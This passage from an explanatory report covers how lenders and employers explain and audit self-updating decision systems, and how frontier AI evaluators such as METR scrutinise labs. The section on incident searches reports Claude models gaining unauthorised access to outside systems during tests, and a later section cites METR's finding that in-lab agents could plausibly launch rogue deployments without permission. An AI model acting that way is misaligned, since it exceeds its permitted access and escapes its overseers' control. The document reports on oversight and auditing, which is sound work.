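Her main problem is income if the lender compares her with all applicants, but time in her job if it compares her with those who narrowly passed. Regulation B's commentary accepts either method, so the lender should record which one it used, along with the March averages. Without that record, it could reload the right model and still give her a different reason from the one it would have given in March.

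The language model makes this harder. "Our system labelled you medium risk" is probably no more specific than "you failed to reach the required score". If note 204 was a principal reason for the label, the lender would have to say so truthfully, even if the reason sounded odd or revealed that the system relied on poor evidence.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, confirmed in a May 2022 circular that creditors must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Under a second circular (CFPB, 2023), creditors using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when those reasons did not accurately describe the refusal, according to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a summary from a community bankers' association.

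The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the agency's general reasoning as being that nobody should rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, so creditors must still give specific reasons, but they can no longer treat the circulars as the agency's current view. In its library entry for the first circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the National Consumer Law Center refers readers to its own paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

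If the lender notified the applicant on 3 March of her right to request reasons, the 60 days ended on 2 May, and her request on 20 May came too late. If she had asked on the last day and the lender had taken all 30 days to reply, it would have retrained the model about 90 times since the refusal. The lender's simplest solution is to calculate the reasons with the March model when it makes the decision and include them in the refusal letter.

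### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that technology. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

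A business must explain its use of the technology beforehand and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. On request, it must also explain the logic well enough for the person to understand how the technology processed her information to produce an output about her. It must tell her the outcome and how it used that output. The explanation may include the parameters behind the output, but the business can withhold trade secrets. This information is about her own case, so the natural reading is that it concerns the version that produced her output.

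The loan applicant may get little from these rules, though, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial privacy. That includes much of the data in a consumer loan application, so she would mainly have to rely on federal credit law. Someone rejected by a retailer's automated hiring system would have a better claim from January, if the retailer is large enough for California's law to cover it. How far a business can summarise the logic of a model that has since changed is still untested.

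### The UK's 2025 reform

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. New Articles 22A to 22D generally allow significant automated decisions that use ordinary personal data, but keep stricter conditions for special categories such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so R-07's four-second reviews would be open to challenge.

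In return for this freedom, the controller must give people information about significant automated decisions made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. UK law also keeps the right of access to meaningful information about the logic involved. The duty to give information about a decision already taken supports an explanation of the March version, but the Act does not say how detailed that explanation must be.

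British courts may take the two EU judgments into account but are not bound by them, because they came after the UK left the EU. A British judge could follow the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because the UK and EU wording on logic is so similar, or accept a more general explanation because Parliament intended to make automated decisions easier. The new rules would apply to an applicant refused in London on 3 March 2026, but the answer to her question about versions would be an inference from their wording.

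### Could the May model satisfy each law?

| Law | General logic or reasons for the case | Would an explanation of the May model be enough? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data, and the result | Probably not, unless it matches the March version | The Court has settled the right to an explanation, but not its application to changed models |
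| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's general role, and the main elements of the decision | Perhaps for the role, but not for elements that have changed | Inference from the wording |
| US Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | No, unless the March factors were the same | Stated in the official commentary for factors "actually" scored; retraining is inference |
| California's 2025 rules | How the technology produced an output about the person | Probably not | Inference, and much loan data is exempt |
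| UK GDPR after the 2025 Act | Information about the decision, and the logic | Probably not | Inference from the wording |

### When the March version no longer exists

None of these laws expressly requires the lender to keep every set of weights. The lender could calculate the main reasons and a counterfactual on 3 March, save them with the trace and delete the model later. Saving a few paragraphs for each refusal would cost almost nothing, and the lender could use them to answer most applicants.

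This approach is weak when an applicant disputes the explanation, as CK did. The saved text would show what the lender's tool had calculated, but an authority could not test whether the explanation was right without the March model and notes.

An older ruling suggests that deletion would not automatically excuse the lender. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that the right of access must extend to the past. After one year, a Dutch authority had deleted its records of who received a man's data, although it kept the data itself much longer. The Court said this did not strike a fair balance unless storing the records longer would place an excessive burden on the authority.

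*Rijkeboer* concerned records of disclosures, not model weights, so it applies here only by analogy. The balance would still seem to weigh against a lender that kept an applicant's file for years but deleted a 500-megabyte scoring model after a week. It would seem more favorable to a company that would otherwise have to store hundreds of copies of a very large model, especially if the company had saved its reasons for each decision at the time and tested them before deleting anything.

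## What do auditors ask to see, and what have they found?

An auditor with access to a lender's records can check whether the reasons given for a refusal are true, which the applicant usually can't do. But "auditor" covers several different jobs, and most of them never involve reading an individual applicant's file.

### Who audits, and what they certify

Internal model validators work for the bank but did not build the model. They supply the "effective challenge" that US bank regulators ask for in their guidance, and they advise the bank on whether the model is sound enough to use. The public rarely sees their reports.

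A conformity assessor decides whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. For lending and hiring systems, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices. So a declaration of conformity for the lender's system would not mean that an outsider had examined it.

Public audit offices check whether government bodies obey the law and manage their work well, and they report to parliaments. They do not certify products. Financial-statement auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. They would study the lender's model if it were used to estimate future loan losses, and they would check who can change the software used to produce the accounts. A lender that wrongly refuses good applicants loses business, but its accounts can still be accurate, so a clean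 opinion is not evidence that the refusals were fair.

Independent evaluators of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), such as the nonprofit METR, have the newest of these jobs. They judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims about its models' risks, and they publish an opinion but issue no certificate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to call this work "auditing", because developers do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. The lender's auditor has an easier task, because records can disprove the claim that "every refusal has a complete trace".

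### Testing an audit trail

Suppose the lender makes that claim about all 365,000 decisions from last year. Before drawing a sample, the auditor writes down what makes a trace valid, to avoid arguing over every failure later. The hash must match a saved model, a change record must explain where the model came from, and someone with authority must have approved the change, or the retraining schedule, before the model went into use.

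If 2% of decisions lack a valid trace, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. The auditor therefore has a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong, although some 7,300 decisions are untraceable. Raising the chance of detection to 95% takes a sample of 149. A clean sample of 60 rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%, so "we tested 60 decisions and found no exceptions" is a weaker statement than it sounds.

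Faults in self-updating systems tend to come in clusters, which a random sample can easily miss. If the lender lost one night's model, all 1,000 of the next day's decisions would be untraceable, but they would make up only 0.27% of the year's decisions. A random sample of 60 has about a 15% chance of including any of them. The auditor would do better to draw one decision for each nightly version. This requires checking 365 decisions instead of 60, but it is certain to expose the missing model, and a program can do most of the checking.

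The auditor can also check the change records against the versions that the servers ran. Suppose the training service produced 362 models, the servers ran 358 of them, and the lender has change records for 357 of those. The four models that never ran may have failed their tests. The one that ran without a change record is a finding. The auditor matches the hashes one by one, because a missing record and a record for a model that never ran would cancel out in the totals.

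Waiver W-17 let the March model run for one day without the age-group comparison. The auditor would also check the dates, to confirm that the lender replaced the model the next day and that nobody wrote the waiver after the fact.

Auditors need to check summaries as well as logs. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models. The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Even without this error, METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

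Next, the auditor can re-perform some decisions with the replay methods already described. The auditor should choose the cases and run them where the lender's staff cannot adjust the result. Re-performing the lender's tests can be even more informative. For example, the auditor could use the saved March model to run the age-group comparison that the lender skipped under the waiver. If the gap were five percentage points and the lender's limit were three, the lender would have put into use a model that failed its own standard.

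Auditors should draw their sample of decisions from a list kept outside the log, such as the numbers on the application forms, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any decision that isn't in it.

A real search for incidents went wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

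Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Random sampling would have helped little, because if each incident sat in a single transcript, a sample of one million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. A weakness of the wider search is that a Claude model reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models and might share their blind spots. An outside auditor could repeat part of that review with a different developer's model.

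### What government auditors found

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. That same month the country's audit office published a framework of basic requirements for auditing algorithms, which it had already tried out, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for public auditors. The government had no such framework of its own.

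The auditors then applied the framework to nine algorithms. Some were simple aids, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address. Others made decisions partly automatically. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that only three passed. The auditors explain in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that they selected the nine through a risk analysis, so the result doesn't imply that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

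They also warned that switching off an algorithm can do harm. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

A wider review followed in October 2024. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5%, or roughly 22 systems, appeared in the official register of algorithms, so an auditor sampling from that register would have missed the other 95%.

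New York's state auditors examined how a city agency enforced a law on automated hiring and promotion tools, not the tools themselves. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use such tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the State Comptroller's auditors studied how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Their December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and faulted both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

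The clearest evidence came from a review of 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. Several of the 17 may have come from the same company. The auditors were testing the department's work, so the comparison doesn't show whether any hiring tool discriminated.

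The department had particular trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted a bias audit. It could not rely on complaints to find them, because applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. So an employer that ignored the law completely could be harder to catch than one that published a poor audit. The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to most of them.

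A later state audit found a similar weakness in the city's oversight of its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use. A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, which may well be progress but doesn't show that the report includes every tool in use.

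### A yearly audit of a tool that changes monthly

Local Law 144 requires one bias audit a year. If a retailer's hiring tool changes every month and the auditor tests the version in use each January, the published result describes only one of the year's twelve versions.

Using a whole year's decisions avoids that problem but can hide a bad month. Bias audits under the law compare selection rates, dividing the share of one group that the tool selects by the share for the group it selects most often. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men every month. It selects 45% of women in eleven months, but after a faulty update it selects only 25% of them for one month. With equal numbers of applicants each month, the yearly rate for women is 43.3%, and the ratio is

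43.3 / 50 ≈ 0.87

which is above 0.8, the level below which US employment agencies generally start to suspect discrimination. In the bad month the ratio was 0.50. The auditor could find it by calculating a ratio for each version, provided that the retailer had recorded which version handled each applicant. At a small employer, though, monthly ratios would vary so much by chance that a single bad one would prove little.

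A yearly audit, like a bank's annual model review, can reveal more about the process of change. Accountants who report on service companies issue two types of report. A type 1 report covers whether controls are well designed on a given date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. An auditor of the hiring tool could take the second approach and check that each of the twelve updates passed its tests and was approved before release. The audit would give some reason to trust the thirteenth update, but the auditor could not vouch for the update itself.

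Evaluators of frontier AI have reached a similar view of one-off tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation and offers a monitoring product, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

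### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers

Vendors often answer questions about audits by pointing to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification body checks these against the standard. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

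At the lender, the certification auditor would ask for the AI policy, the risk assessments, the assessments of how its systems affect people, the results of internal audits and evidence that staff had corrected past failures. An annex lists controls, including one on event logs. The organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. It can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

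The certificate does not guarantee that any particular model or decision is sound. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, no maximum gap between groups and no required fields for a decision trace, so a certified lender could have a sensible procedure for approving updates and still approve a bad one. Certification is also not a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act, and it applies only within a stated scope. A certificate for the mortgage department is irrelevant to someone refused a personal loan, so a customer should ask for the scope and the list of excluded controls.

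The certificate does have one advantage over a test of a model, because the procedure it covers can stay the same when the model is retrained. It may still describe how the lender approves updates long after the lender has replaced any version that was tested.

### What frontier evaluators may see and publish

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The same report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats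 for eleven months. An auditor who tested the filters only on the public service could have missed this.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

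METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, although METR made minor changes after the company commented.

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much deeper access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report that only a reader of both could have found. The public version stated that AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was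 just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The public still cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence behind them, which is the situation Cotra warns against.

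The terms of auditors' access differ between companies and projects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. But in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

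Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a restriction that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

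An earlier pilot involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

| Assessment | What the evaluator could examine | The company's control over publication | What the evaluator may disclose about limits |
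|---|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Veto and redaction, neither used | Whether the company redacted anything |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence |
| METR's four-company pilot | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information | Redaction, or silent withdrawal before approving any disclosure | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
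| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Redaction, and no results about internal-only models | Requests that OpenAI refused, and the effect on conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | The effect of redactions and of refused confirmations |

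The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for systems that change quickly, because a problem may appear in a version the company never releases. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, even if the public does not.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to new safety commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

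These commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will apply. Early auditors might first have to judge whether the standards are any good, which is harder than checking whether a company has followed them.

### Should auditing be continuous?

The cost of auditing a system every night, when it changes every night, depends largely on how much of the work needs a person. If an auditor needs half an hour to examine one trace, a sample of 60 takes 30 hours. Examining a sample that size every night instead of once a year would take 10,950 hours, or roughly the working year of six people. Once written, a program that matches hashes, counts application numbers and compares approval dates costs very little to run each night. The lender could automate those checks and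 save the auditor's time for questions of judgement, such as whether the reasons given for a waiver were good.

Continuous auditing can also weaken an auditor's independence. If the auditor's program can block a bad update, the lender will come to rely on it as one of its own controls, and the auditor will then be assessing their own work at the end of the year. Auditors who share an office with the staff they assess may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

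METR is unusually open about such pressures. Its account of the four-company pilot acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the option of silent withdrawal and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell how the report would have differed without those relationships.

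Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, because it discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. A month later, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports, which answers part of the criticism, but METR still relies on Anthropic to grant it access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that the bank cannot withdraw.

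Some of the new arrangements reduce the pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocol includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A lender could similarly have its own staff run the nightly checks and an outside firm test those checks every quarter, on cases the firm picks without notice. It could also change firms every few years, though each new firm would first have to learn how the system changes.
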